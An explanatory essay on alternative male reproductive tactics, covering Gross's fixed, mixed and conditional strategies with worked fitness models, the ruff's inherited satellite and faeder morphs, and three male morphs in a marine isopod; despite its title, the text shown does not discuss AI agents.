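# Conditional and genetically fixed alternative reproductive tactics, and what they suggest about deception among AI agents

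## Two ways a population can keep both honest and thieving males

Alternative reproductive tactics are distinct ways in which members of the same sex and species obtain offspring. They occur in most major groups of animals, mostly among males. In the usual pattern, one male gains access to females by fighting, courting or building a nest, and another male exploits his effort. Taborsky, Oliveira and Brockmann, in *The evolution of alternative reproductive tactics* (2008), expect the bias towards males because a female that leaves her eggs in another female's nest still has to produce the eggs, whereas a thieving male can skip defence, display and nest-building.

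Some dung beetles of the genus *Onthophagus* have both guarding and thieving males. The female lays her eggs in a ball of dung inside a tunnel. A male guards the opening, and his horns help him keep rivals from reaching her, according to Discover magazine. In these species, large males have full horns and small ones have rudimentary horns or none (Emlen 1997). A small male has little chance in a fight at the entrance, so he tries to sneak a mating instead. He is a thief only in the sense that he lives off another male's effort, and he need not mislead anyone to do it. Some thieves do mislead their rivals. A female mimic, for example, is a male whose looks or behaviour lead rivals to treat him as a female.

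If sons simply took after their fathers, whichever kind of male left more offspring, guards or sneakers (males that dart in or hide to fertilise eggs without courting or guarding), should eventually replace the other. Biologists have two main explanations for why both persist, and they differ over what a male inherits.

### Strategies, tactics and three possible arrangements

A strategy is the inherited rule that decides which tactic an individual uses, and a tactic is the behaviour or body form that the strategy produces. "Fight when larger than a certain size, otherwise sneak" is one strategy with two tactics. A morph is a distinct body form within one sex of a species, such as the horned or the hornless beetle. A morph's appearance doesn't show whether it comes from a special gene or from a rule that all the males share. Taborsky and colleagues treat "tactic" and "strategy" as synonyms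 because researchers who describe a new case seldom know anything yet about the genes behind it. That is a fair point about fieldwork, but the distinction is hard to avoid when explaining how two kinds of male can coexist.

Fitness is the average number of surviving offspring, or more exactly the long-run rate at which copies of a gene or type accumulate. Sneakers that mature a year early may mate less often each season than guards and still be as fit, because more of them survive to breed. The average must also include males that father no offspring. Saunders and Shuster (2019), in *Bateman Gradients and Alternative Mating Strategies in a Marine Isopod*, warn that field samples tend to concentrate on males that are mating, which makes the conventional males look more successful than they are. If two guards out of ten father five offspring each and the other eight father none, the guards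 average one offspring each, but counting only the two successful guards would give an average of five.

The classification that most later work uses, or argues with, comes from the Toronto zoologist Mart Gross. Gross, in *Alternative reproductive strategies and tactics* (1996), distinguished three arrangements. In a fixed polymorphism two or more inherited types live in one population and each individual keeps its type for life (Gross's own term is "alternative strategies"). In a mixed strategy every male carries the same rule and the rule picks tactics at random, for example fighting with probability 0.3 and sneaking with probability 0.7. In a conditional strategy, too, all males share one inherited rule, but it produces different tactics in different circumstances. Each arrangement comes with its own predictions:

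| Arrangement | Genes behind the tactics | What settles a male's tactic | Average success of the tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed polymorphism | Different gene variants in different males | The type he inherits | Equal |
| Mixed strategy | The same rule in all males | Chance, at inherited odds | Equal |
| Conditional strategy | The same rule in all males | His standing among rivals | Unequal, except at the point where males switch |

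The first and last arrangements in the table are harder to tell apart than they look there, because sons can resemble their fathers under either one. Large beetles may have large sons, and if every beetle follows the rule "grow horns when large", horned fathers will tend to have horned sons even though no gene for horns separates them from hornless males. Gross therefore asks for breeding evidence that particular gene variants are inherited in Mendelian ratios and determine a male's form. He also suggests changing a young animal's prospects before it has developed into one form or the other. A male of an inherited type should develop as he would have anyway, while a male with a conditional strategy should develop differently. In *Onthophagus* beetles, changing the larva's diet and growth can alter which form the adult takes, which is strong evidence against fixed types in these beetles.

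### When success depends on how common the thieves are

The classic explanation for a fixed polymorphism is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. In an invented example, sneakers make up a share *p* of the males, fighters make up the rest, and each male passes his type to his sons. A sneaker's fitness is 1.6 − 3*p* and a fighter's is 1.1 − 0.5*p*. Sneaker fitness falls steeply as *p* rises because sneakers compete with one another for the same unguarded moments. Fighter fitness falls more slowly because fighters lose only a little to each extra sneaker.

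The two types have equal fitness when 1.6 − 3*p* = 1.1 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.2. At that share, both have a fitness of 1.0.

Suppose sneakers are rarer than this, at *p* = 0.05. A sneaker's reproductive success is then 1.45 and a fighter's is 1.075. The sneakers' share of the next generation is their share of all the offspring, which is 0.0725 out of 1.094, or about 6.6 per cent. Their share keeps rising as long as they reproduce more than fighters do. If *p* starts at 0.4, a sneaker's success is 0.4 and a fighter's is 0.9, and the sneakers' share drops to about 23 per cent in one generation. From either starting point, the population moves back towards one sneaker in five.

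At the balance point, sneakers are a fifth of the males and father a fifth of the offspring. The two shares would match even if the numbers were different. *Sexual selection on population-level mating opportunities drives morph ratios* (2021), a study of fig wasps, points out that models with inherited types generally predict that each type's share of the males should equal the share of offspring it fathers. Field workers can check this prediction by counting.

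This reasoning comes from the game theory that John Maynard Smith brought into biology. A London Review of Books review of his book, *Evolution and Theory of Games*, explains that a strategy that did better than another would spread, so in a stable population they do equally well. It adds that the stable outcome need not be the best one for the species. In the invented example, every male would earn 1.1 in a population without sneakers, but every male earns 1.0 at the balance point. Sneakers still invade because the first of them earns nearly 1.6.

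Both types can persist only if the two fitness lines cross. If sneaker fitness were 0.9 − 3*p*, even a lone sneaker would have lower fitness than the fighters around him, and an inherited sneaking type would die out. Gross adds that at least one type must do worse as it becomes more common, or the population won't return to its earlier mix after a disturbance. He is therefore wary of any report of equal success that comes without evidence of this stabilizing effect.

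The mite *Rhizoglyphus robini* is well studied but does not appear to meet this requirement. Some males are fighters, with a thickened pair of legs that can puncture a rival, and others are unarmed scramblers. Fighters father a higher proportion of fighters, which suggests that the type is inherited. Yet Taborsky and colleagues report that experiments on the species did not find the expected advantage for whichever form was rare. What keeps both forms in the population is therefore an open question, and evidence of inheritance alone cannot answer it.

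A mixed strategy would produce the same balance without genetic differences between males. If every male sneaked at random on a fifth of his opportunities, sneaking would again make up a fifth of all attempts and yield 1.0. Gross could not find one documented case of this. Proving one would require showing that the tactics are equally successful, that their success depends on their frequency, that all males share a single rule, and that the tactics arise purely by chance. Earlier candidates had either failed later tests or belonged in another category from the start.

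### When success depends on a male's standing

Gross proposed a different model for conditional strategies, based on status-dependent selection, in which the better tactic depends on an individual's competitive standing relative to its rivals. In Gross's illustration, a 10-centimetre animal sneaks when its rival measures 15 centimetres, while another animal of the same size has higher status and fights because its rival measures only 5 centimetres.

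Give each male a status *s*, spread evenly through the population from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. Suppose fighting gives him a fitness of 2*s* and sneaking gives him 0.3 + 0.5*s*, so strength helps with both but helps far more in a fight. The two tactics are equal at *s* = 0.2, where each gives a fitness of 0.4. This is the switchpoint, the size or status at which an individual does equally well with either tactic. A male does better by sneaking below it and by fighting above it.

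Sneakers have statuses between 0 and 0.2 and an average success of 0.35. Fighters have statuses between 0.2 and 1 and average 1.2, more than three times as much. By the previous model's logic the sneakers should decline, but here they persist. A male at *s* = 0.1 has a success of 0.35 by sneaking and would have only 0.2 by fighting, so he could not get the fighters' average by behaving as they do.

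Selection in this model compares whole rules, and each rule is carried by both strong and weak males. Averaged over all statuses, "always fight" has a payoff of 1.0, "always sneak" has 0.55, and "sneak below 0.2, otherwise fight" has 1.03. Moving the switchpoint to 0.1 or 0.3 lowers the average to about 1.02, so selection tends to keep it where fighting and sneaking have equal payoffs. The argument assumes that a male's status is largely independent of his rule, so that carriers of one rule are not systematically weaker than carriers of another.

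*Do alternative reproductive tactics facilitate evolutionary rescue?* (Riederer and Weissing, 2025) revisits a model by Robert Knell and Jonathan Parrett in which males in poor condition sneak and males in good condition compete in contests. The earlier model fixed the switchpoint at a value where many males sneaked who could have done better by competing. When Riederer and Weissing let the switchpoint evolve in simulations, it consistently moved down, so fewer males sneaked. They argue that sneaking is adaptive only where it brings a male at least as many offspring as a contest would. This result comes from a model that assumes sneaking brings few offspring.

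Gross lists what it would take to fully demonstrate a conditional strategy in a living species. Individuals must share the same inherited rule and must in some sense choose between tactics according to their status. The tactics must have unequal average success but equal success at the switchpoint, and each male must do better with the tactic he chooses than he would with the alternative. As of 1996, no study had shown all of this for any one species. Equal success at the switchpoint was usually the missing evidence, because showing it takes a great many paternity measurements on males of middling status. Much of the evidence for conditional strategies therefore shows only that males change tactic with their circumstances, in a way that seems to benefit them.

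### "The best of a bad job"

Biologists often describe sneaking as "the best of a bad job", a tactic that brings less reproductive success on average but is still the better choice for the males that use it. Partridge's encyclopedia entry *Making the Best of a Bad Job* (2017) and Taborsky and colleagues both trace the idea to a 1980 essay by Richard Dawkins. The male at *s* = 0.1 fits this description, and horseshoe crabs seem to fit it too. Gross reports that younger, stronger males pair with a female, while older males, typically in poor condition, gather round the couple as satellites. DNA tests indicated that the satellites fertilised about 40 per cent of the eggs and the paired males about 60 per cent.

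Calling sneaking "the best of a bad job" implies that each male uses the tactic with the higher payoff for him, and that the thieves are the weak males. Only the first follows from the strategy being conditional, because which males steal depends on the payoffs. If the two payoff lines were swapped, so that sneaking yielded 2*s* and fighting yielded 0.3 + 0.5*s*, the switchpoint would stay at 0.2, but the weakest fifth of males would fight, for an average of 0.35, and everyone stronger would sneak, for an average of 1.2. Fighting would then be the best of a bad job. Sneaking might favor strong males in this way if it required speed, for example, or enough reserves to mature early.

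Males above the switchpoint use the tactic whose payoff rises faster with status. If both payoffs rise with status, these males must also have a higher average payoff than the males below, because each of them gets more than the payoff at the switchpoint and each male below it gets less.

A tactic's payoff can also fall as status rises, as it might where a small body is better for hiding. Taborsky and colleagues mention such selection, with large size favoured for guarding and small size for stealing. Suppose the payoff is 2*s* for fighting and 2 − 2*s* for sneaking. The lines cross at *s* = 0.5, and both groups average 1.5. A conditional strategy therefore produces equal average success without inherited types or frequency dependence, so equal success alone cannot prove a fixed polymorphism.

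Strong thieves exist in nature. In the goldeneye duck, the oldest females can keep a nest of their own and also lay eggs in the nests of younger females. In the damselfish *Stegastes nigricans*, the largest males in a colony hold nests and steal fertilisations from their neighbours, and in blue tits, the males that females prefer have a partner and also father chicks elsewhere. *Should Attractive Males Sneak* (2013) adds that male red-winged blackbirds with nests of their own often sire young in nearby nests. These animals steal as well as breeding honestly, so they are not a perfect match for the swapped lines, in which a male uses one tactic or the other, but they do rule out the idea that only weak competitors steal. Gross complained that researchers had for years attached the "bad job" label to sneakers because they assumed a lower average fitness, and he urged them to consider that some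 sneakers might do better than fighters. His main candidate was the coho salmon, in which the faster-growing young males become sneakers.

### Both kinds of selection at once

The two models can apply together, and neither is tied to one kind of inheritance. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, object that Gross's three categories sort animals by how their morphs develop, which is a separate question from what keeps the morphs in the population. For example, males can develop into sneakers because of their circumstances and still do better when sneakers are few.

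A small change to the status example shows that they are right. Suppose sneaking yields 0.5 − *p* + 0.5*s*, where *p* is the share of males that sneak, so that its payoff falls as more males do it. Fighting still yields 2*s*. If only 5 per cent of males sneak, every male with a status below 0.3 would gain by sneaking. If 40 per cent sneak, only those below about 0.07 would. The population settles when the share of sneakers equals the switchpoint, which is again 0.2. Sneakers still average 0.35 and fighters 1.2. Average success remains unequal despite frequency dependence, because frequency dependence equalizes the payoffs of the two tactics only at the switchpoint.

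Gross recognized that the two forces could act together and called for a theory that solved for both. He also pointed out that the environment shifts the balance in either model. Male guppies court less and sneak more when a dummy predator is nearby, presumably because courtship makes them conspicuous. In another mite, *Sancassania berlesei*, fighters do well in sparse populations but suffer from constant fights in dense ones. Taborsky and colleagues describe an experiment that raised larvae from three wild populations either alone or in groups of up to 40. Most of the males raised alone became fighters, and the proportion fell as group size increased. This species is closely related to the mite in which fighters tend to father fighters, so even close relatives can differ in which arrangement they have.

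### Gross's verdict

Gross judged that mixed strategies were unknown and fixed polymorphisms very rare, while hundreds of cases in the literature were best read as conditional strategies. Later surveys largely agree but separate the categories less sharply. According to *Spider mite mothers adjust reproduction and sons' alternative reproductive tactics* (2019), purely genetic tactics are rare and conditional ones frequent, but combinations of the two are also frequent, partly because males can inherit different switchpoints. Stephen Shuster and Michael Wade rejected Gross's conclusion, and *The status of the conditional evolutionarily stable strategy* (2007) found faults in both his model and their critique of it.

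Gross based his claim that fixed polymorphisms are rare on a short list. He accepted only three serious candidates and found gaps in the evidence for each. One was the swordtail *Xiphophorus nigrensis*, a small freshwater fish in which three variants of a gene on the Y chromosome seem to produce small males that sneak, large males that court, and intermediate males that do both. Michael Ryan and two colleagues had estimated the males' mating success and chances of surviving to maturity, and concluded that fitness was equal. But their margins of error were wide, they had pooled the intermediate males with the large ones, and nobody had tested whether any of the three types did better when it was rare. The evidence for a marine isopod with three kinds of male had similar gaps.

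The third candidate was the ruff, a wading bird whose males display to females on shared mating grounds. Dark-feathered residents defend small courts there and share them with white-feathered satellites. A 1995 breeding study had traced the difference to two variants of a single gene, the kind of evidence Gross wanted for an inherited type. Nobody had yet measured whether residents and satellites do equally well over their lives.

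## Ruffs: three kinds of male, fixed by inheritance

The ruff (*Calidris pugnax*) is a sandpiper that breeds across northern Eurasia. In spring the males gather on shared mating grounds called leks. Females visit the leks only to mate, then nest and rear their chicks alone. Gross discussed two kinds of male when he assessed the species in 1996, but there are three, and biologists have since found the stretch of chromosome that separates them. They know much less about how many young each kind of male leaves over his life.

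About 80 to 90 per cent of males are independents, which usually have dark feathers. Gross called them residents, but ruff researchers use that word only for an independent who holds a territory. Each independent tries to defend a court of about one square metre against the others. Satellites, which have white feathers, make up about 10 to 20 per cent of males and have no court. A satellite joins an independent on his court, behaves submissively and displays beside him, then mates when the independent is distracted. The remaining 1 or 2 per cent are faeders, small males without ornamental feathers that look and behave like females and sneak matings on the lek.

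Of these males, only the faeder deceives others. A satellite's plumage identifies him as a satellite, and the independent benefits from his presence. According to Spezie, Dinya and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct space-use patterns are associated with alternative reproductive tactics in lekking ruffs*, joint displays draw females and matings to the court of the displaying pair. The satellite helps the independent in this way but also competes with him for those matings.

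### From breeding records to an inverted chromosome

In the 1995 breeding study, David Lank and colleagues found that the satellite variant is dominant, so a single copy is enough to make a male a satellite. The study did not cover faeders. To find out how faeders arise, Lank, Farrell and colleagues added two of them, caught on migration in the Netherlands, to a captive flock descended from Finnish eggs (*A dominant allele controls development into female mimic male and diminutive female ruffs*, 2013).

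The flock had never produced a faeder before the two newcomers arrived. They and their faeder sons fathered 42 sons, of which 55 per cent were faeders, while the 171 sons of independents and satellites included none. Nearly half of the faeders' 40 daughters were also unusually small, weighing about 74 grams compared with 91 for other females. These roughly one-to-one ratios would be expected from a dominant variant when the father has one copy and the mother has none. The small daughters showed that females carry the variant too, although they have no obvious use for a body suited to mimicking females.

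In 2016 two research groups published ruff genomes and traced the satellite and faeder variants to the same part of chromosome 11. Satellites and faeders both have an inversion there, a long segment that runs in the reverse direction. Lank and colleagues had thought that the two variants probably lay in different places in the genome.

A bird inherits one copy of this chromosome from each parent, and the two copies normally swap pieces when the bird makes eggs or sperm. An inverted segment does not line up with an ordinary one, so the swapping almost stops there. The roughly 100 genes inside the inversion therefore pass from parent to chick as a block, called a supergene. This is how a single inherited difference can change a male's size, plumage, hormones and behaviour together.

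Independents have two ordinary copies of the segment. Faeders have one ordinary copy and one inverted copy. Satellites do too, but their inverted copy is a patchwork in which ordinary sequence has replaced some of the inverted sequence. No bird has two inverted copies, because one end of the inversion cuts through CENPN, a gene that cells need in order to divide. Among 38 captive-bred young whose parents both carried the satellite version, 20 had no inverted copy, 18 had one and none had two. A quarter should have had two if such birds could survive.

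Every satellite and faeder therefore also has an ordinary copy, which it passes to about half of its young. A male keeps his type for life, but his sons may be of a different type. When a faeder mates with an independent female, for example, about half of their sons are independents.

### How old the types are

In the parts they have never exchanged, the ordinary and inverted versions differ at about 1.4 or 1.5 per cent of positions, which corresponds to about 3.8 million years of separation at the usual mutation rates for birds. The satellite version arose later, when a faeder-like chromosome exchanged pieces with an ordinary one. One of the 2016 papers dated that exchange to about 500,000 years ago, but *Low Mutation Load in a Supergene Underpinning Alternative Male Mating Strategies* (Hill, Enbody and colleagues, 2023) dated it to about 70,000 years ago.

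The older estimate came from comparing satellites with independents in the exchanged pieces. Hill and colleagues found that, in those pieces, a satellite chromosome differs from an independent's no more than two independents' chromosomes differ from each other. Ordinary variation among independents therefore accounts for all the differences, so they can't be used to date the exchange. Hill's team instead compared satellite and faeder chromosomes in the parts that both inherited from the original inversion. They counted 601 single-letter differences in 2.15 million letters, or 0.028 per cent, which gives a date of about 73,000 years ago. This more recent date seems better supported, though strictly it marks when the satellite and faeder lines split, and the exchange could have happened later.

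The figure of 3.8 million years is uncertain. A segment that almost never swaps pieces, and that never occurs in two copies in a living bird, should collect harmful mutations over that time, but Hill and colleagues found surprisingly few. They suggest that the inversion may be much younger and may have entered ruffs through interbreeding with a relative that has since died out, in which case 3.8 million years would be the age of the split between the two lineages. They found no source among the 15 related species they checked, so the idea remains a conjecture.

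### A gene that converts testosterone in the blood

Breeding independents have a lot of testosterone in their blood and little androstenedione, a weaker hormone that the body can convert to and from testosterone. Satellites and faeders have the reverse pattern. *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs* (Loveland, Zemella and colleagues, 2025) linked the difference to HSD17B2, a gene inside the supergene. It codes for an enzyme that converts testosterone into androstenedione.

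The team first measured gene activity in the brains, glands, livers and testes of 36 males during the breeding season. HSD17B2 was more active in satellites and faeders than in independents in several tissues, including the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps to regulate hormone production. The inverted copy of the gene supplied at least 80 per cent of the gene's output in satellites' brains and at least 91 per cent in faeders' brains.

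The testes of satellites and faeders contained seven to eight times as much testosterone as those of independents, and about 20 times as much androstenedione. The researchers had expected little testosterone there, because more of the enzyme should mean less of the hormone. Genes for the early steps of hormone production were more active in the testes of satellites and faeders, while HSD17B2 had low activity in the testes of all three morphs. Satellites and faeders evidently make plenty of testosterone, but little of it stays in circulation.

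Blood samples from nine more males suggested that in satellites and faeders, the enzyme HSD17B2 converts much of the testosterone after it enters the blood. The enzyme was far more active in their blood than in any other tissue tested, but almost inactive in the blood of independents, as it is in human blood. The testes of satellites and faeders can therefore keep the testosterone that sperm production needs, while less of it acts on the rest of the body. The brain normally adjusts the testes' output to the hormone level in the blood, so the low level there may also help explain why the testes produce so much.

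The enzyme itself also differs among the three morphs. Loveland and colleagues made each version in the laboratory and measured how fast it converted testosterone at different concentrations. They then divided each version's top speed by the testosterone concentration at which it reached half that speed. This ratio, which indicates how well the enzyme works when testosterone is scarce, was 4.9 for the independent version, 6.7 for the satellite version and 16.3 for the faeder version. The satellite enzyme had the highest top speed but needed much more testosterone to approach it.

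The satellite and faeder versions of the enzyme share four amino acid changes. The team tested an engineered enzyme with only one of them, the replacement of leucine with phenylalanine at position 279. In a test tube, its efficiency score was 9.9, about twice that of the independent version. In the living bird, the gene's high activity in the blood adds to the effect.

The evidence that HSD17B2 lowers testosterone in the blood is strong. Its effect on the males' behaviour is less certain, because the study did not alter the gene in living birds and about 100 other genes are inherited in the same block. Loveland and colleagues say only that the hormone differences may underlie the differences in aggression. The white plumage of satellites probably has another cause. Hill and colleagues consider the pigment gene MC1R, also inside the inversion, the leading candidate.

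### Balanced genes and unequal males

The frequency-dependent model of sneakers and fighters requires males of both types to be equally fit, since only males pass the types on. That model doesn't apply to ruffs, because daughters inherit the same chromosome versions as sons. Selection acts on each version in both sexes, so higher fitness in one sex can offset lower fitness in the other.

*Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* (Giraldo-Deck, Loveland and colleagues, 2022) examined how these gene versions affect females. The researchers followed 186 captive females for three breeding seasons: 118 with two ordinary copies, 48 with the satellite version and 20 with the faeder version. They incubated the eggs and reared the chicks by hand under standard conditions, so differences in survival should reflect the eggs themselves and not the mother's care.

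Faeder females laid fewer and smaller eggs, and their embryos died more often. In the time an independent female takes to lay 100 eggs, she would produce about 25 fledglings, a satellite female about 16 and a faeder female about 3. The satellite figure is too uncertain to show a real difference from independents. The faeder figure is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 0.5 to 16, because only six of the 20 faeder females laid fertile eggs. But that whole range is below the range for independents.

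A version that reduces the number of young females raise will decline until it disappears, unless males with it father more young than other males. Every chick has one mother and one father, so half of the gene copies in each generation come through females and half through males. Suppose that the version is equally common in both sexes and that females with it raise a fifth as many young as the average female. For the version to remain as common in the next generation, males with it must father 1.8 times as many young as the average male, because the mean of 0.2 and 1.8 is 1.

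Embryos that inherit two inverted copies die, and satellites and faeders have to make up for this loss as well. Hill and colleagues estimate that the satellite version makes up about 5 per cent of all copies of the chromosome and the faeder version about 1 per cent. If ruffs mate without regard to type, about 6 per cent of the inverted copies that parents pass on will be lost this way.

Giraldo-Deck and colleagues used these costs and the frequencies of the morphs in a wild population to calculate how well each kind of male must do for the gene frequencies to stay constant. In the last column, 1 is the average for all males.

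| Male morph | Share of eggs he and his kind must fertilise | Success required per male (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76% | 0.94 (0.90–1.00) |
| Satellite | 22% | 1.20 (0.93–1.35) |
| Faeder | 2.4% | 2.94 (1.91–3.10) |

On these figures, a faeder has to fertilise about three times as many eggs as an independent. Faeders are under 1 per cent of the males in the calculation but must fertilise 2.4 per cent of the eggs, so the rule that each type's share of the males should match its share of the offspring fails here. The gene variants are still in balance, because faeder males' high success offsets faeder females' poor success. For satellites the range includes 1, so the calculation doesn't show that they must do better than the average male.

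Faeder males need most of their advantage to make up for how poorly faeder females breed. The researchers repeated the calculation as if females of all three types bred equally well, so that the males had to make up only for the embryo deaths. Faeder males then needed to fertilise about 1 per cent of the eggs, or about 1.2 times the average per male. When the researchers assumed instead that faeder females raised no young at all, the share the males needed was only slightly higher than with the females' measured output.

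Faeder males would need to achieve these numbers, but nobody in the study observed them doing so. The calculation assumes that morph frequencies are stable, that birds mate without regard to type and that the three types survive equally well. Longer lives could make up for poor breeding only if faeders lived implausibly long. Faeder females would have to live about eight times as long as independent females if the compensation came only through females, or faeder males about three times as long as independent males if it came only through males. The aviary results may also exaggerate or understate how poorly faeder females breed in the wild.

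The value of 2.94 is also somewhat doubtful because it depends on frequencies estimated from very few faeders. By the simple averaging above, doubling the males' success would roughly make up for females that raised nothing. The published value is apparently higher because faeders made up a larger share of the females than of the males in the wild sample used to calculate it. But that sample contained only one faeder male and one adult female with the faeder version, and the published range accounts for uncertainty about the females' breeding, not about these frequencies. It is safer to conclude that faeder males must do well above average than to rely on a factor of three.

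We can infer where the balance lies from the above-average success of faeder males, but something must also restore that balance after a disturbance. The embryo deaths help a little, because they become more frequent as inverted versions spread. Giraldo-Deck and colleagues propose that faeder males also do best when they are rare (frequency-dependent selection). That would make sense for a mimic, but they did not test it.

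### What observers have counted in the wild

No field study appears to have measured how many offspring faeders father. Lank and colleagues noted in 2013 that earlier comparisons of the morphs had considered only the mating success of ornamented males, which leaves faeders out. The best evidence that faeder males reproduce well is therefore indirect. The faeder version persists even though females that carry it breed poorly, at least in captivity. Faeders also have disproportionately large testes, which could help their sperm compete when a female mates with several males.

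Even for independents and satellites, the claim of equal success rests on assumptions about matings that nobody saw. Van Rhijn (1983), in *On the maintenance and origin of alternative strategies in the Ruff*, reported equal copulation success for the two, provided that almost all matings take place on leks and that both morphs spend the same proportion of their time there. Widemo (1998), in *Alternative reproductive strategies in the ruff, Philomachus pugnax*, found that satellites had low mating success on leks. He suggested that they might still match independents over a lifetime by living longer, breeding over more years, or mating away from leks and during migration, but he had not measured these gains.

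Tracking data show how much a count at one lek can miss. For *Large-scale sampling of potential breeding sites in male ruffs* (2025), Kempenaers, Valcu and colleagues fitted satellite transmitters to males caught in the Netherlands and followed 82 of them into the breeding season. Males tracked for the whole season visited a median of 11 potential breeding sites and travelled about 4,400 kilometres. The median stay at a site was two days. A male who fails at the observed lek may succeed at another a thousand kilometres away, and a male who succeeds there may also succeed elsewhere. Differences in success measured at one lek could therefore be too large or too small.

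Kempenaers and colleagues found no difference in these movements between the three morphs, but only two of the tracked birds were faeders. To measure faeders' success properly, researchers would need to test the paternity of chicks from many nests over a wide area. The genetic markers for this exist, but faeders are so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

### Conditional behaviour within a fixed type

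A male's genes determine his type, but he could still be able to change his behaviour. If satellites and faeders hold no courts only because independents keep them off, some of them should claim courts when no independents are present. Spezie and colleagues tested this in an aviary in Germany during the breeding seasons of 2023 and 2024. They divided the aviary into pens of four by five metres, each with five males and 15 or 16 females. Some pens held males of a single type, while others held three independents, one satellite and one faeder. Cameras above the pens recorded the males, and image-recognition software tracked their positions.

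Independents penned only with their own kind behaved territorially, keeping to small, separate areas and returning to the same places from day to day. Satellites and faeders did not become territorial when independents were absent. Their areas did not shrink or move apart, and they stayed closer to one another than they did to the other males in the mixed pens. Satellites often displayed together, sometimes in threes. Both satellites and faeders had lower testosterone than independents, whether or not independents were present.

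The experiment used only ten males of each morph in the single-morph pens, and it tracked where they stood, not how often they fought. Spezie and colleagues accept that satellites and faeders may adjust their aggression in ways the tracking would miss. But the two morphs did not take vacant ground, which counts against the idea that they are independents waiting for an opening. Inherited types can be more flexible than this. In the swordtail *Xiphophorus nigrensis*, one of Gross's other candidates for a fixed polymorphism, males of the sneaking type can switch to courtship when experimenters remove the larger males.

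Independents that cannot hold a court move about without one. Researchers call these males marginals, and they are often young or in poor condition. Independents that defend a court at a lek are called residents. According to Van Rhijn, a resident is strongly attached to a single lek, while a marginal seems to sample many. *Variation in Lek Attendance and Copulation Success* (Vervoort and Kempenaers, 2020) reports that residents have higher mating success than marginals. A marginal can become a resident if his prospects improve, but he cannot become a satellite.

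This looks like a conditional strategy within a fixed type, because every independent inherits the same equipment for fighting and display, and his age and condition affect whether he holds a court or roams. Roaming may be the best of a bad job for a marginal, but showing this would take evidence that he would do still worse by staying to fight. The tracking studies add little on this point. The males in the aviary could not move between leks, and Spezie and colleagues could not clearly identify marginals among them. Kempenaers and colleagues found that yearling and older independents roamed to a similar extent, but they had complete records for only five yearlings.

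Any test of whether the morphs are equally successful must count marginal males as independents, because they belong to the same inherited type as the males that hold courts.

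## Marine isopods: fighters, female mimics and hidden males with equal mating success

*Paracerceis sculpta*, another of Gross's three candidates for a fixed polymorphism, is a small crustacean related to woodlice. It lives on the shores of the northern Gulf of California and breeds inside the chambers of sponges. Males that fail to attract females are easier to count in this species than in the ruff, because a biologist can open a sponge and find the male that holds it alone inside.

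*The Reproductive Behaviour of α-, β-, and γ-Male Morphs in Paracerceis sculpta* (Shuster, 1992) reports the body lengths of three kinds of male. Alphas, about 81 per cent of males, average 6.6 millimetres. An alpha sits in the opening of a sponge with his long tail appendages pointing outwards and guards the females inside. Betas, about 4 per cent, average 4.3 millimetres and look like females, which average 4.9. Gammas, about 15 per cent, average only 2.7 millimetres.

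A female breeds once. She enters a sponge that an alpha already occupies, sheds the rear half of her outer covering and can then mate for about 24 hours. After that she sheds the front half and broods her young for three weeks. Females at different stages often share a chamber, and Shuster reports as many as 19 with a single alpha.

Taking a sponge by force is hard. When Shuster put an alpha beside another of matching size and age that had already settled in an artificial sponge, the resident kept his place in 67 of 84 trials. One intruder pulled on a resident for about 17 minutes before getting him out. Betas avoid such contests by deceiving alphas. They imitate a female's courtship, and alphas respond to them as they would to females. Gammas look like juveniles, but this does not seem to fool an alpha, who uses his legs and tail to throw them out. They rely instead on being small and quick,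 and get in by repeatedly trying to slip past him.

These males don't seem able to change type. For *Alternative Reproductive Behaviors*, the 1987 paper that first described the three morphs, Shuster kept more than 50 wild-caught males in the laboratory until they died, and none grew or turned into another morph. Dissections showed that gammas have the largest sperm stores for their size and alphas the smallest, which would make sense if the two smaller morphs often have to compete with another male's sperm.

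### Three alleles at one gene

Shuster and Sassaman (1997), in *Genetic interaction between male mating strategy and sex ratio*, traced the morphs to a single gene but did not isolate it. They used a marker, the gene for the enzyme phosphoglucomutase, which comes in several versions. Particular versions went with particular morphs within a family, but versions and morphs were not significantly associated across the whole population.

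The results suggest that a second gene, close to the enzyme gene on the same chromosome, determines a male's morph. If the enzyme gene itself did, the same version of it should go with the same morph in every family. Parents usually pass on the two genes together, which produces the association within families. Over many generations, though, chromosomes exchange pieces and the pairings change, so a version that goes with betas in one family may go with alphas in another. Shuster and Sassaman named the second gene *Ams*, for "alternative mating strategy", and concluded that it has three variants, or alleles, one for each morph.

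Shuster (2008) reports in *The expression of crustacean mating strategies* that the beta allele is dominant over the other two, and the gamma allele over the alpha allele. An alpha must therefore have two alpha alleles. If the animals mate at random, the shares of the three morphs imply that about 90 per cent of the alleles are alpha, 8 per cent gamma and 2 per cent beta. About nine in ten betas would then also carry an alpha allele and pass it to half their young. As with the ruff supergene, a male keeps his type for life but can have sons of another type.

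*Ams* also affects whether an animal becomes male. Shuster and Sassaman found evidence that *Ams* interacts with another gene, *transformer*, and with an inherited factor outside the chromosomes. Some combinations make an animal change sex, which biases the sex ratio of its family. This complicates any claim about fitness, because an allele that turns some sons into daughters gains or loses copies in a way that can't be measured by counting males' matings.

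### Two years of monthly samples

In 1987 Shuster supposed that betas and gammas had lower fitness than alphas but still did better than the least competitive alphas. Shuster and Wade reached a different conclusion in *Equal mating success among male reproductive strategies in a marine isopod* (1991), using monthly samples of the wild population taken over two years between 1983 and 1985.

When a sponge holds one alpha and several females, the obvious step is to credit him with all of them. When it holds two or more males, its contents don't reveal who fathered the young. Shuster (1989), in *Male alternative reproductive strategies in a marine isopod crustacean (Paracerceis sculpta)*, had used genetic markers to measure how the three morphs divide fertilisations among themselves. Estimates for shared sponges depend on paternity measurements of this kind. Shuster's 2008 chapter gives the resulting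 averages for 555 males:

| Males counted | Number | Average mates per male | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alphas | 452 | 1.52 | 1.36–1.68 |
| All betas | 20 | 1.25 | 0.39–2.11 |
| All gammas | 83 | 1.37 | 0.92–1.82 |
| Alphas with at least one mate | about 310 | 2.22 | 2.05–2.39 |

The three averages are statistically indistinguishable when all alphas are counted. The last row leaves out the roughly three in ten alphas that had no mate, which raises the alpha average to 2.22, significantly above the other two morphs. A study that left these alphas out would make the female mimics and hidden males seem to be settling for a less successful tactic.

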